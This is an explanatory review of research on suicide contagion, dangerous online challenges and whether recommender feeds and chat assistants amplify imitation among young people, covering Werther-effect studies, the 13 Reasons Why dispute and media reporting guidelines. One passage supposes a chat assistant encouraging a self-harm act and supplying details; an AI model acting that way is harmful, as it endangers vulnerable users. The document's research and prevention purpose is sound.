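# Whether AI systems amplify dangerous imitation among young people

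## What is dangerous imitation, and how could AI systems change its spread?

Dangerous imitation is copying an act that can seriously injure or kill the person who copies it. Its two main forms among young people are self-harm and stunts that circulate as online challenges. Both kinds of imitation predate the internet, and people have worried about suicides that follow a famous example since at least the 1770s. More recently, ranking systems have come to choose much of what teenagers see on video apps, and some teenagers take their questions and distress to conversational AI.

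Public argument about AI systems tends to conflate three claims: that a system shows or says something harmful, that young people encounter it, and that more of them are hurt as a result. Each claim needs its own evidence. A researcher with a test account can establish in an afternoon that a system produces harmful material, but this doesn't show whether more young people are hurt.

Anyone struggling with thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or worried about someone else, can get help now. In the United States, people can call or text 988 to reach the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, which is confidential and open day and night. In the United Kingdom and Ireland, people can call Samaritans on 116 123. The International Association for Suicide Prevention lists crisis centres in other countries. If someone is in immediate danger, the number to call is the local emergency number.

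### Challenges, self-harm and contagion

A dangerous challenge is a stunt that people film, post and invite others to repeat, with a real risk of serious injury. For example, a teenager might post a video of a reckless climb under a hashtag and dare viewers to match it. Many online challenges are harmless dances or charity drives, and researchers have been slow to agree on what the term covers. *Understanding youth participation in social media challenges* (Kobilke and Markiewitz, 2024) reviewed 66 studies and found that only 15 defined it. The review proposes sorting challenges by both danger and intent, because a well-meant challenge can still be dangerous. One well-known charity challenge led to reports of heart failure. Challenges with harmful intent came up 106 times in the 66 studies and those with good intent 16 times, so the research is not a reliable measure of how common dangerous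 challenges are.

Self-harm means deliberately injuring or poisoning oneself, whether or not the person intends to die, so it includes suicide attempts. Many American researchers use a narrower term, non-suicidal self-injury, which covers only acts without intent to die. A finding about one may not hold for the other.

Suicide contagion is a rise in suicidal acts caused by exposure to other suicides. For example, after a pupil dies by suicide, a schoolmate who was already struggling might make an attempt that she would not have made had she never heard of the death. When the exposure comes through the media, researchers call this the Werther effect, after the novel whose hero some readers of the 1770s reportedly copied. The Papageno effect is a fall in suicidal thoughts or acts after exposure to stories of people who coped. It is named after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who gets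 through a crisis with help from others. Reporting guidelines advise journalists, and now platforms and users, on how to cover suicide without prompting imitation. They aim to reduce the Werther effect and increase the Papageno effect.

Researchers use the word "contagion" inconsistently. *Suicide Contagion* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 340 publications and found that a fifth used it to mean only a cluster, which is several suicides closer together in time and place than would normally be expected. Another 11% gave no clear definition. Treating clusters as contagion is circular because it takes the closeness of the deaths as proof that one led to another, when a shared cause, such as a poorly managed institution, may explain them all. Clusters also account for a small share of suicides, about 6% of those by young people and 2% of those by adults in Australia, according to *A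 Pilot Case-Control Study of the Social Media Activity*. Contagion could be rarer than that if many clusters have other causes, or more common if single imitative deaths usually go unnoticed.

### From seeing to copying

In the psychologist Albert Bandura's classic account of learning by observation, an observer has to notice an act, remember it, be able to reproduce it and have some reason to do so. In an experiment published in 1965, children watched a film of an adult attacking an inflatable doll. Those who saw the adult punished copied the attack less than the others did, but the difference disappeared when Bandura offered rewards for reproducing it. All the children had learned the act, but what they saw happen to the adult affected whether they copied it. A challenge video that ends in laughter and has many likes shows viewers both how to do the act and that it is rewarded, while a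 participant who ends up in hospital is probably less likely to post the result.

Cheng and colleagues recount a 1960s theory by the psychologist Ladd Wheeler, in which contagion happens only to a person who is already inclined towards an act, holds back because of some inner restraint, and then sees somebody else do it without punishment. On this view, exposure has little effect on most people but a considerable effect on a few.

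Dangerous behaviour can also spread by changing beliefs about what is normal or admired. A suicide within a group may make other members readier to regard suicidal behaviour as an acceptable response to stress. Cheng and colleagues expect this to work more slowly than direct imitation, and it can reach people who never heard of the original death. Self-injury may influence friends' beliefs in a similar way, since they can see it or hear about it more easily than suicidal thoughts. With online challenges, the view count and the earlier imitations on screen serve as evidence that the behaviour is normal.

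People also copy those they identify with. In *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale*, Shaman, Kandula and colleagues (2024) say that a celebrity's suicide can affect strangers because they are familiar with or identify with the person who died. Many researchers believe that adolescents are especially susceptible to this, but the evidence is incomplete because none of the publications in Cheng and colleagues' review started from the suicide of an older person. Young people may seem more susceptible partly because of what researchers chose to study.

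The last route is through the choice of method. A vivid account can make one method come to mind more readily in a crisis, and suicides by a particular unusual method have risen after news reports of it. Methods differ greatly in how often they kill, so this route can change how many people die even if the number of attempts stays the same. This is why guidelines ask reporters to leave the method out.

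None of this means that talking about suicide is dangerous in itself. According to *A qualitative systematic review of experiences and perceptions of youth suicide*, no empirical evidence supports the widespread belief that discussing suicide increases it, though that belief has shaped public policy.

### Why friends may act alike without copying

In a harmless case, two friends, Ana and Ben, take up running within a month of each other. Ben may have copied Ana. But they may have become friends because both already liked running, or because they met at a sports club. Perhaps both are restless, and this drew them first to each other and then to running. Or a park may have opened next to their street. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, give a similar list, which also includes literal infection, and point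 out the practical difference. Stopping Ana will tend to stop Ben if he is copying her, but it will have no effect on him if they merely resemble each other.

*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) uses the usual terms for the two rival explanations, homophily and environmental confounding. Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties. Environmental confounding occurs because people with ties also tend to share surroundings that affect them both. Both are plausible for self-harm. *A systematic review of controlled studies of suicidal and self-harming behaviours* suggests, in discussing teenagers who have lost a friend to suicide, that vulnerable adolescents are more likely to spend time with others at similar risk, and that the stresses they share then increase that risk.

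Shalizi and Thomas prove that timing alone cannot show that one friend influenced another if an unrecorded trait affects both friendship and behaviour. Suppose that trait is restlessness, and Ana's running in May predicts her friend Ben's in June. Ana's running is evidence that she is restless and, because friends tend to be alike, that Ben is too. Ben's restlessness affects whether he runs in June, so Ana's running would predict his even if she had no influence on him. Adjusting for Ben's earlier running does not solve the problem, and neither does adjusting for age, school or any other trait that fails to capture the restlessness. A researcher has to measure the hidden trait well, make strong assumptions about it, or find a situation in which it did not affect who became friends.

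*Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches* (Cohen-Cole and Fletcher, 2008) showed how easily the standard methods for detecting peer influence can mislead. It applied them to data on several thousand American adolescents to test whether acne, headaches and height spread between friends, which they do not. Having a friend with acne appeared to raise a teenager's odds of acne by 62%, having a friend with headaches appeared to raise the odds of headaches by 47%, and height seemed to spread as well. The estimates for acne and headaches were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect, but the estimate for height was not. After adjustment for shared surroundings, all three effects shrank and none remained statistically significant.

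Studying colleges that assign roommates helps avoid this problem, because the students do not choose each other. *Peer effects on risky behaviors* used such assignments and found that a roommate's habits affected binge drinking, but found little evidence of any effect on self-injury or suicidal thoughts. It also found that students' earlier risky behaviour predicted how close their friendships became, which is an example of homophily. However, roommates may not be best friends, and college students are older than the teenagers of most concern.

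*Direct Socialization of Suicide Risk in Adolescent Friendships* (Long, Walter and colleagues, 2026) followed 93 pairs of close friends aged 12 to 19 for six months. Each friend filled in a questionnaire on suicidal thoughts, plans and intent at the start, after three months and after six. Friends' scores were correlated at the start, at about 0.5, but across the whole sample one friend's score did not predict later change in the other's. However, when an adolescent had self-injured in the past year, their score at three months predicted a rise in their friend's score at six. This result needs further testing because only 42 participants had such a history, the effect ran in one direction and over only one of the two intervals, and the hypotheses were not registered in advance. It is consistent with Wheeler's view that influence depends heavily on who is involved.

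### What a feed and a chat assistant do

A recommender system is software that chooses and ranks what each user sees, mostly by predicting what will hold their attention. TikTok says its system starts with a large pool of videos that have passed moderation. For each video, it estimates how likely the user is to like, share, comment on, finish or skip it, and combines these estimates into a single score. It then ranks the videos by score, replaces some that are too similar, and applies further rules, one of which keeps videos by under-16s out of recommendations. The system treats watching a longer video to the end as a strong sign of interest and living in the same country as the video's creator as a weak one, according to TikTok (2023). The code that X published in January 2026 also ranks posts by how likely users are to engage with them, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code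 drops*.

None of the predictions that TikTok lists concerns whether a viewer will be better or worse off. Safety depends on moderation and on rules applied alongside the score. If a harmful video gets past these, and unhappy teenagers watch it for longer than other people do, the ranking can show it to more unhappy teenagers, even though nobody intended this and the system has no label for unhappiness. Researchers look for such patterns with audits, in which they run artificial accounts and record what a platform shows those accounts. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026) reports an audit in which accounts that lingered on mental-health videos soon received far more of them than accounts that did not.

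A chat assistant is a general-purpose conversational AI such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A companion app, such as Replika or Character.AI, uses similar technology, but its maker markets it as a friend, partner or character. Both write a reply one word or part of a word at a time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of an unfinished sentence about a woman who, instead of turning left, turned some other way, which could continue with "right", "around" or "back". The model estimates how likely each continuation is, picks one with some randomness, and repeats the process. The same question can therefore get different answers, so a single alarming or reassuring reply is weak evidence of how an assistant usually behaves.

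Language models first learn to predict text by training on vast amounts of it. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this stage pre-training. OpenAI describes a second stage that aligns the model with human values and preferences. Developers use this stage to teach an assistant to decline dangerous requests and direct people in distress towards help.

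Feeds and assistants differ in their audience, which is important for imitation. A feed selects existing content and shows the same video to thousands of people, while an assistant writes something new for one person in response to what that person has just typed. The assistant can discourage an act, try to delay it and suggest someone to call, or it can encourage the act and provide details.

### Counting the copies

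A little arithmetic shows where each kind of system could make a difference. Divide the audience into groups that differ in vulnerability. Then:

expected copies = the sum, over all groups, of (people reached × chance that each one copies)

Amplification is the number of harmful copies that occur with an AI system in place, divided by the number that would occur without it. A value of 2 means the system doubles the harm, 1 means it makes no difference, and 0.5 means it halves it.

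In this example with invented figures, one million people each see a video of a dangerous act once. Of every 100,000 vulnerable viewers, 50 copy the act, compared with 1 of every 100,000 other viewers. In the first case, the audience is a cross-section of the public, and 2% of viewers are vulnerable. In the second, a feed chooses the audience based on what it has learned about who watches such videos to the end, and 10% of viewers are vulnerable.

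| Invented example | Vulnerable viewers | Copies among them | Other viewers | Copies among them | All copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-section of the public | 20,000 | 10 | 980,000 | 9.8 | about 20 |
| Feed that favours the vulnerable | 100,000 | 50 | 900,000 | 9 | 59 |

Amplification is 59 divided by 19.8, or about 3, even though the number of views is the same. Doubling the audience while keeping it a cross-section of the public would have produced only about 40 copies. A platform that reports only how often people saw a harmful video therefore leaves out who saw it, which may matter more. If a feed kept the video away from every vulnerable viewer and still delivered a million views, the number of copies would fall to 10.

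How much the targeting matters depends on the gap in risk between the groups. Let *r* be the number of times likelier a vulnerable person is to copy, *a* the vulnerable share of the audience without the feed, and *b* their share with it. For a fixed number of views:

amplification = [1 + *b*(*r* − 1)] ÷ [1 + *a*(*r* − 1)]

The result is about 3 when *r* is 50, as in the table, and 1.3 when *r* is 5. If everyone were equally likely to copy, it would be exactly 1, whatever the feed did. So an audit that finds harmful videos concentrated on certain accounts shows at most that *a* and *b* differ. Estimating the effect on injuries also requires an estimate of *r*, which has to come from studies of people.

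A chat assistant can change the chance that viewers copy a video without changing how many people see it. If half of the 20,000 vulnerable viewers in the cross-section talk to an assistant about what they saw, and the conversation halves their chance of copying it, the expected total number of copies falls from 19.8 to 17.3, an amplification of about 0.87. If the conversation doubles their chance, the total rises to 24.8, and amplification is 1.25. An assistant can also change how badly a person is hurt, by giving or withholding detail or by getting help in time. Severity needs a separate measure because ten copies that end in bruises give the same amplification as ten that end in intensive care.

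This division between feeds and assistants is rough. A feed can raise the chance of copying too, by showing the same act repeatedly or surrounding it with signs of approval, and an assistant can introduce an idea the user had not encountered. The two effects can also compound, since a feed may show a video to the people whose next conversation with an assistant could most affect whether they copy it.

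The sum also leaves out onward spread. People film challenges and post them, so one copy can prompt others. If each copy leads on average to *m* further copies, with *m* below 1, the eventual total is the first round divided by (1 − *m*). With an illustrative *m* of 0.2, 20 copies become 25. Shaman and colleagues built similar feedback into a model of suicide in the United States. The model divides people into those who are thinking of suicide and those who are not, and includes the memory of those who have died. Three contact rates govern how strongly some people's suicidal thoughts and deaths affect others. When the researchers fitted the model to crisis-line calls and death records, the rates jumped after celebrity suicides and returned to their earlier level within about two weeks. The size of the estimates depends on the model's form and starting assumptions, including that contagion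 accounts for 10% of suicide deaths.

The ratio also depends on what "without it" means. Without a ranked feed, a teenager might see posts in chronological order, watch television, or hear about the stunt at school the next day. Without an assistant, the same teenager might have typed the question into a search engine, asked a friend, called a helpline or told nobody. A mediocre answer from an assistant could lower the risk for someone who would otherwise have told nobody, and raise it for someone who would have called the helpline.

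## Does publicity about a suicide lead others to copy it?

Before the 1970s, the evidence for the Werther effect was mostly anecdotal. The American sociologist David Phillips tested the effect statistically in *The Influence of Suggestion on Suicide* (1974), using newspapers and suicide figures from Britain and the United States for 1947 to 1968. According to *Operationalising Memetics*, a later account of his work, he estimated the expected number of suicides from periods when no front page carried a suicide story. He then compared that estimate with the number of suicides in periods when such a story ran.

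Suicides rose after the stories, more so when the publicity was greater, and mainly in the area where the story had appeared. These two details are more persuasive than the rise itself. A recession might increase suicides in the same month as a prominent death, but there is no reason to expect that increase to vary with the amount of publicity or the area a newspaper serves. Bollen and Phillips, in *Imitative Suicides*, then examined television news and daily suicide figures. They found that American suicides increased after a heavily publicised story but not before it, and that the effect probably lasted no more than ten days.

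However, the newspaper result was not entirely robust. The link between prominent front-page suicides in general and the national suicide rate disappeared when later work extended the American data to 1977 and adjusted for unemployment, season and war.

### How before-and-after studies work

Most research on the Werther effect still follows Phillips's method. Researchers use earlier figures to forecast how many suicides would have occurred without the publicity, and treat the difference between the forecast and the actual number as the effect. Fink, Santaella-Tenorio and Keyes (2018), in *Increase in suicides the months after the death of Robin Williams*, did this for the American actor, who died in August 2014. They forecast 16,849 suicides in the United States from August to December, but there were 18,690, or 1,841 more. They report an increase of 9.85%, which is the excess as a share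 of the actual deaths. As a share of the forecast, the usual way to express an increase, it is 10.9%.

The estimate depends on the forecast. Suicide rates drift up or down over the years, vary with the seasons, and tend to stay high for more than one month at a time. A researcher who ignored these patterns might attribute a rise between February and April to a film released in March, even though the same rise happens every spring. Even a good forecast cannot account for some other event in the same few weeks. One check is to repeat the analysis on an outcome that publicity about suicide should not affect, such as homicide. If homicides also go up, something other than the publicity is probably responsible for the rise in suicides.

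Even an accurate forecast leaves two problems. The figures cover whole populations, so they do not show whether the people who died had seen the coverage. And a follow-up of a few weeks cannot show whether the coverage led to additional deaths or only brought forward deaths that would have happened a few months later.

### The pooled evidence on news

*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, a 2020 meta-analysis in the *BMJ* by Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, combined the better studies of this kind. It included only studies that compared suicides before and after real news coverage, counted deaths rather than attempts, and had a follow-up of two months or less. It excluded fiction, data from before the end of the Second World War, repeat analyses of the same deaths, and studies of emerging methods that had been rare before the coverage. The search found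 8,823 references, and 31 studies qualified. None had a low risk of bias, so the main estimates come from the 20 with a moderate risk.

The results are rate ratios, which divide the suicide rate after the coverage by the rate expected without it. Amplification is the same kind of ratio, with an AI system in place of news coverage.

| What the media reported | What the studies counted | Studies | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) | Median follow-up |
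|---|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | All suicides | 14 | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18) | 28 days |
| The method a celebrity used | Suicides by that method | 11 | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.44) | 28 days |
| One more article about suicide of any kind | All suicides | 5 | 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008) | 1 day |

Suicides rose by 13% after coverage of a celebrity's suicide, and suicides by the reported method rose by 30%. The rise in the total suggests that some people died who would not otherwise have died in those weeks, because the total would have stayed the same if publicity had only led people to switch methods.

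The third row is less reassuring about ordinary reporting than it looks, because it is not comparable with the other two. It gives the effect of a single extra article, usually over a single day. If the effect multiplied from one article to the next, ten more articles would mean 2% more suicides, with a plausible range from 3% fewer to 8% more. The five studies also combined every kind of story, including any about people who had coped, which may reduce suicides. They found no average effect, but some reports could still do harm while others do good.

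The 13% is also an average over very different cases. The rise was 17% for entertainers and 8% for other celebrities, who included regional politicians few people would have known. Three of the 14 studies were about Robin Williams, and leaving out two of them lowered the overall estimate to 10%. A test also found signs that studies with small or null results had gone unpublished, which would make the 13% too high. The same test found no such signs for the 30%.

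Neither figure is an estimate for young people. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues excluded studies confined to one age group, and where a study concentrated on teenagers, they used its figure for the whole population. This was a sensible way to keep researchers' choice of subgroup from distorting the result, but it means the best evidence on news cannot show whether teenagers react more strongly than adults.

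### The sceptics' case

Some journalists have resisted reporting guidelines, arguing that this evidence is not good enough, and some findings support them. An earlier meta-analysis by the sociologist Steven Stack covered 55 studies, and only 36% of them found a Werther effect. Shaman and colleagues note that suicides rose in Canada and Australia after Robin Williams's death, but that researchers found no significant increase in England and Wales. Before-and-after studies also cannot prove that publicity caused a rise in suicides.

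The 36% is a weaker objection than it seems. A small study can easily miss a real effect, so counting how many studies found one is a poor way to combine them, and Stack's total did not account for their quality. Pirkis (2018), in *Suicide and the news and information media*, reviewed 56 studies of newspapers and found that the vast majority pointed to an association. The association appeared under almost every research method and grew with the amount of coverage. Studies of individuals help with the question of cause, because researchers know what each participant saw. According to Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, such studies have found that harmful stories can worsen mood and increase suicidal thoughts, especially in people who have considered suicide before. This evidence concerns suicidal thoughts rather than deaths, but it shows a step that population figures cannot.

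Daniel Romer, the leading critic of the claims about *13 Reasons Why* discussed below, accepts that news coverage can be contagious, which lends the idea some further support. The Wilson Quarterly's *Coverage that Kills* describes a 2006 study of six American cities in which he and two colleagues set out to test the idea more stringently than earlier work had. An unrelated cause could explain any one of the rises in suicides, but to explain them all it would have to follow the timing, the place, the amount of coverage and the fame of the person who died. Heavy coverage of a celebrity's suicide very probably leads to some further deaths. The size of the effect is less certain, and 10% may be nearer the truth than 13%.

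### Fiction

The evidence on films and television drama is much more limited. *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues, 2021) found only 12 usable studies, six of suicides and six of attempts. Its main estimate, an 18% rise in suicides with a confidence interval from 9% to 27%, comes from the only two studies of suicides that were good enough to include. Both were about the first season of *13 Reasons Why*, a Netflix series about a teenage girl's suicide, so the estimate covers one programme in two countries. Members of the review team had led both studies.

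Only one of the four older studies found an association. The studies had serious flaws, and the programmes they examined varied a great deal. One programme was largely about the Samaritans' work in preventing suicide, and there is little reason to expect it to have the same effect as a story centred on a death. The two better studies together showed a 33% rise in suicide attempts, but the interval ran from a 16% fall to more than a doubling. There were again signs of publication bias.

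An earlier meta-analysis concluded that fiction has no effect. The 2021 review criticises it for combining experiments with population studies, and deaths with symptoms of depression. The criticism is fair, but evidence on other programmes is still missing. Any conclusion about whether fiction raises suicide rates therefore depends heavily on data from the spring of 2017.

### The dispute over *13 Reasons Why*

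Netflix released the whole first season of *13 Reasons Why* on 31 March 2017. Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates*, analysed monthly American suicide rates from 2013 to 2017, adjusting for seasonal variation and a rising trend. In April 2017 the rate among 10- to 17-year-olds was 29% higher than expected (confidence interval 9% to 53%). They found no significant change in suicides among adults, or in homicides, which they used as a check. Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States*, separately found a rise confined to young people. The Jakarta Post's *'13 Reasons Why' linked to uptick in US adolescent suicides* (2019) puts that rise at 13% among 10- to 19-year-olds from April to June.

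Bridge and colleagues also estimated that 195 additional young people died between April and December, with an interval from 168 to 222. That interval is much too narrow. The 195 is the difference between about 1,350 actual deaths and a forecast, but the interval is what one would get if the 195 were a direct count of deaths. Chance variation in the actual number alone would give a margin of about 70 either way, before allowing for error in the forecast.

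Two of their findings did not fit the explanation. They had expected the effect to be largest among girls because the main character is a girl, but the rise was clear only among boys. The increase for girls was 15%, which could easily have been chance. The rate was also already above the forecast in March, although the series was not available until the last day of that month.

Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, analysed the same data after removing the long-term trend and the correlation between neighbouring months. The April rise among boys remained, but it was no larger than the one in March, and he found no increase over the three months after the release. Suicide among young men aged 15 to 19 had risen by 20% from 2016 to 2017, as part of a climb that began in 2008. Romer thought this increase was far too large for one television series to have caused,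 and argued that using a forecast that failed to anticipate it would mean attributing the effects of other causes to the series. Girls showed a small rise in April with no similar rise in March, which is closer to what contagion would predict, but it was not statistically significant.

Bridge and colleagues pointed out in their reply, *Romer study fails at following core principles of reanalysis* (2020), that Netflix had been showing trailers to young people throughout March. They said that their models allowed for the trend, that Romer's did not account for seasonal variation, and that he had reproduced their main result for boys. They also suggested that boys might identify with the girl's distress, or with a male character who makes a suicide attempt. Romer answered in *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"* (2020) that there was little sign of public attention in March. Twitter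 discussion of the series increased in April, and Google searches about suicide did not noticeably rise until the first week of that month. He added that one of the original models could project only a straight-line trend, while the trend for boys was curving upwards.

Romer had called for weekly figures, and he later analysed them himself. His own institute, the Annenberg Public Policy Center, describes the result in *Seasonal changes in adolescent suicide explain controversial '13 Reasons Why' findings*. Adolescent suicides appear to follow the school year, and the apparent effect of the series disappeared once he accounted for this and other factors. A separate study, *In-person schooling and youth suicide*, found the same link with the school calendar in American data from 1990 to 2019. Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2024) disputed Romer's analysis in *Letter to the Editor*,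 and in his *Response to Niederkrontenthaler et al* (2023) he rejected the idea that the question was settled.

The school year cannot fully explain why April 2017 had the highest monthly suicide rate among 10- to 17-year-olds in five years, because the same seasonal pattern recurs every April. The explanation must also include the rising trend. But the March figures are a serious problem for the claim that the series was to blame, unless trailers did about as much harm as the episodes. An effect is plausible, but the national figures do not establish it.

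Part of the trouble is that the numbers are small. Before the release, an average of 116 Americans aged 10 to 17 died by suicide each month. Chance alone typically shifts a count of that size by about 11, its square root. A 13% rise, the estimate for celebrity news, would add 15 deaths, which is hard to tell from normal monthly variation. Anyone looking for the effect of a video app or a chat assistant in national figures for teenage suicide will face the same problem.

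### Clusters among adolescents

Contagion can also follow a death that never makes the national news, and researchers look for it in clusters of suicides. In the Australian figures given earlier, clusters make up a larger share of suicides among young people than among adults. Shaman and colleagues cite estimates of that share for young people ranging from 0.8% to 10.3%.

School is one likely reason for the difference between young people and adults. It brings hundreds of people of the same age together every day, so almost everyone hears about a death and many knew the person. An adult's colleagues, neighbours and friends are less likely to know one another. Shared pressures and existing friendships could produce a cluster without much imitation, but some evidence suggests that imitation plays a part. Shaman and colleagues cite a study of friendship networks in which young people who knew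 of a suicide attempt were more likely to develop distress and suicidal symptoms, even after adjustment for other influences.

Local newspaper coverage may contribute to teenage suicide clusters. In the United States, newspapers carried an average of 7.4 stories about suicidal people after the first death in a cluster, compared with 5.1 after similar deaths that were not followed by a cluster. The stories after the first death in a cluster were more often on the front page and more often described the person and the act in detail. The extra coverage may have helped cause the later deaths, or the first death may have shaken the community more and so drawn more coverage.

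Only a minority of those who hear of a death seem to be at risk. An early model described by Shaman and colleagues used records from three local clusters to estimate that 15% to 30% of the population was susceptible after the first death. In the model, some of these people stop being susceptible before they act on any suicidal impulse, presumably because others support them. If that is right, helping a school in the first weeks could prevent later deaths, even though nobody can tell which pupils were in danger.

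### A model of contagion after celebrity deaths

The excess deaths after a celebrity's suicide could arise in two ways. People who were already thinking of suicide might become likelier to act, or more people might start thinking of it. The model by Shaman and colleagues , outlined in the previous section, tries to separate the two. In its two equations for contagion, *N* is the American population, *B* the people who are not thinking of suicide, *I* those who are, and *R* the public's fading awareness of people who have died by suicide:

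daily rate at which people in *B* start thinking of suicide because of others = *β* × *I*/*N* + *ε* × *R*/*N*

daily rate at which people in *I* die by suicide = *γ* + *τ* × *R*/*N*

Here *β* is the influence of people who are thinking of suicide on those who are not, and *γ* is the rate at which people in *I* would die without contagion. The memory of the dead influences people who are not thinking of suicide through *ε*, and those who already are through *τ*. For 2013 and 2014 the model starts with 15.4 million people in *I*, each with a risk of about 7.5 in a million per day, which gives 115 deaths a day.

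The researchers then adjusted the three contagion rates until the model matched recorded deaths and calls to the national crisis line. After Robin Williams's death, *τ* tripled, *β* rose about tenfold and *ε* rose more than a thousandfold. The increase in *ε* is so large partly because *ε* is tiny in ordinary weeks, when hardly anyone in a country of more than 300 million has heard of any particular person who has died. After two celebrities died three days apart in 2018, the increases in *τ* and *ε* were about half as large. These estimates support both explanations.

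The contagion rates fell back within two weeks, but the number of people thinking of suicide stayed high for longer. In the model, people leave that group at a rate of 0.49% a day, so the average stay is about 200 days. If this is realistic, a short burst of publicity could leave people at risk for months, and a 28-day study would miss part of that effect.

The timing of the two-week burst is uncertain because the researchers smoothed monthly death figures into weekly ones. The evidence for it must therefore come largely from the crisis-line calls. Shaman and colleagues acknowledge that people may also call more often because the news has publicised the crisis line. If so, the model would overstate how many people had begun to think of suicide. The model also treats the whole country as one population, so it gives no separate estimate for young people.

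### When the news arrives through social media

Most of this evidence comes from older media. In the literature review *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* (2021), 65 of the studies, a clear majority, were about newspapers and television news. Internet research has been more descriptive. In the review by Pirkis, 33 of the 50 internet studies only described what was online, compared with one of the 56 newspaper studies. Such studies can establish that harmful material exists, but not that it caused any deaths.

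The effect of celebrity deaths does not seem to have faded as readers moved online. In the *BMJ* meta-analysis, studies published in 2016 or later showed a 16% rise in suicides, compared with 6% for those from 2011 to 2015, although Robin Williams's death may account for much of the recent figure. This evidence is indirect, because people who read about a death on social media usually hear of it from television and friends too. *Online propagation of emotions* (2025) looks directly at how people reshare social media posts after celebrity suicides, but it studies the spread of emotion, not of suicidal acts. A surge of distressed posts is also hard to interpret because, as Shaman and colleagues point out, social media can both amplify suicidal thoughts and record thoughts that have already spread.

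A before-and-after study needs a date on which most of the audience saw the same thing, such as the day a story ran on a newspaper's front page. Streaming makes that date less clear because viewers can watch whenever they like, as the 2021 review of fiction notes. Personalised feeds make it even less clear. One teenager may see a clip about a death within the hour, another may see it three months later, and a third may see dozens like it because she lingered on the first. National figures average over all of them, so serious harm to a small group might not show up. To find it, researchers would need to know who saw what and when, and the platforms hold those records.

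## Do reporting guidelines reduce imitation?

The World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Association for Suicide Prevention publish the main international reporting guidelines. The fourth and current edition, WHO's *Preventing suicide* (2023), lists six things for journalists to do and eight to avoid. Such guidelines are usually voluntary, although some professional bodies have written them into their codes of practice.

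### What the guidance asks for

Most of the 14 recommendations aim to block one of the ways people come to copy an act. Reports should leave out both the method and the location. Mestas and Arendt (2023) explain in *A Longitudinal Dynamic Perspective on Quality in Journalism* that details about a location can help make it known for suicides. If an editor insists on including the method, WHO asks for a single mention, in general terms and in the middle of the story. It also advises against pictures and video of the scene, which readers may recall during a crisis of their own.

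Other rules are meant to keep reports from implying that suicide is normal or admired. Journalists should not lead with these stories or keep repeating them, and should leave the word "suicide" out of most headlines. Coverage of a celebrity's suicide should focus on the person's life and the harm the death does to others, since glorifying the death may suggest that society honours it.

Reporting guidelines advise against blaming a suicide on a single cause, partly because many factors contribute to any suicide. The rule also limits how much readers identify with the person who died. If a report attributes a death to a break-up, readers who have just been through one may see themselves in that person. Quoting a suicide note or final messages carries the same risk.

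WHO also asks journalists to say where people can find help, give accurate facts about suicide and tell stories of people who coped. It suggests naming only a few services, because a long list can overwhelm readers. It also suggests avoiding lists of myths, because people tend to remember the myth and forget the correction. Two further recommendations are meant to protect bereaved interviewees and journalists themselves.

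### The Vienna case

The best-known evidence that guidelines save lives is in Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess (1994), *Imitative suicide on the Viennese subway*. Suicides on the subway rose sharply from 1984 to mid-1987, when sensational coverage was common. The Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention then wrote guidelines and held discussions with the press, which agreed to stop reporting individual cases. Subway suicides fell by 75% in the second half of 1987 and stayed low for five years. Suicides and attempts together fell from 19 in the first half of 1987 to 3 in the second, according to the review *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads*.

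Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if the risk had been constant all year and the cases independent, a split this uneven would occur less than one time in a thousand. But the campaign began because the numbers had risen sharply, and an unusual peak is often followed by a fall even without intervention. Five years of low figures make a temporary dip unlikely, though a local wave of imitation could also have ended on its own. Sonneck and his colleagues found no significant association between clusters of these suicides and press reports, which counts against the claim that the reports were driving them. And because newspapers agreed to drop the subject, the case is stronger evidence for not reporting suicides than for reporting them carefully.

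WHO also credits the guidelines with a 20% fall in Vienna's overall suicide rate. This is hard to reconcile with the size of the Werther effect. After a celebrity's suicide, suicides rise by an average of 13% for 28 days, which adds only about 1% to the year's total. Preventing several such rises a year would reduce suicides by a few per cent. *Subway-Suicide in Vienna (1980-1990)*, Sonneck's own survey of the two largest Austrian dailies, concluded that any influence of the press was substantial only for particular methods.

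A later time-series analysis of the whole of Austria estimated 81 fewer suicides a year after the guidelines, with a confidence interval from 13 to 149. Most of the reduction came in regions where the cooperating newspapers had the most readers. As in Phillips's newspaper study, the regional pattern is better evidence than the national total.

Still, this evidence comes from one country with one starting date. Such a study can show that the trend changed when the guidelines arrived, and changed most where they should have had the most effect. It cannot rule out that the cause was another change in the late 1980s, such as better treatment for depression, that happened to reach the same regions. Introducing guidelines in different regions on randomly chosen dates would be a much stronger test. *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots*, a systematic review, found no study other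 than the Vienna work that had tested reporting guidance at a particular site.

### How well newsrooms comply

*Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 before-and-after studies from 11 countries. The ratios below compare how often articles followed a recommendation before and after the guidelines came out. A ratio of 1.33 means articles were a third more likely to follow it afterward.

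| Recommendation | Studies | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Give accurate facts about suicide and prevention | 13 | 1.56 (1.30 to 1.88) |
| Leave out the method | 12 | 1.33 (1.15 to 1.53) |
| Avoid giving a single cause | 10 | 1.16 (1.02 to 1.33) |
| Say where to find help | 8 | 3.48 (0.92 to 13.10) |
| Tell stories of coping | 7 | 2.04 (0.83 to 5.03) |
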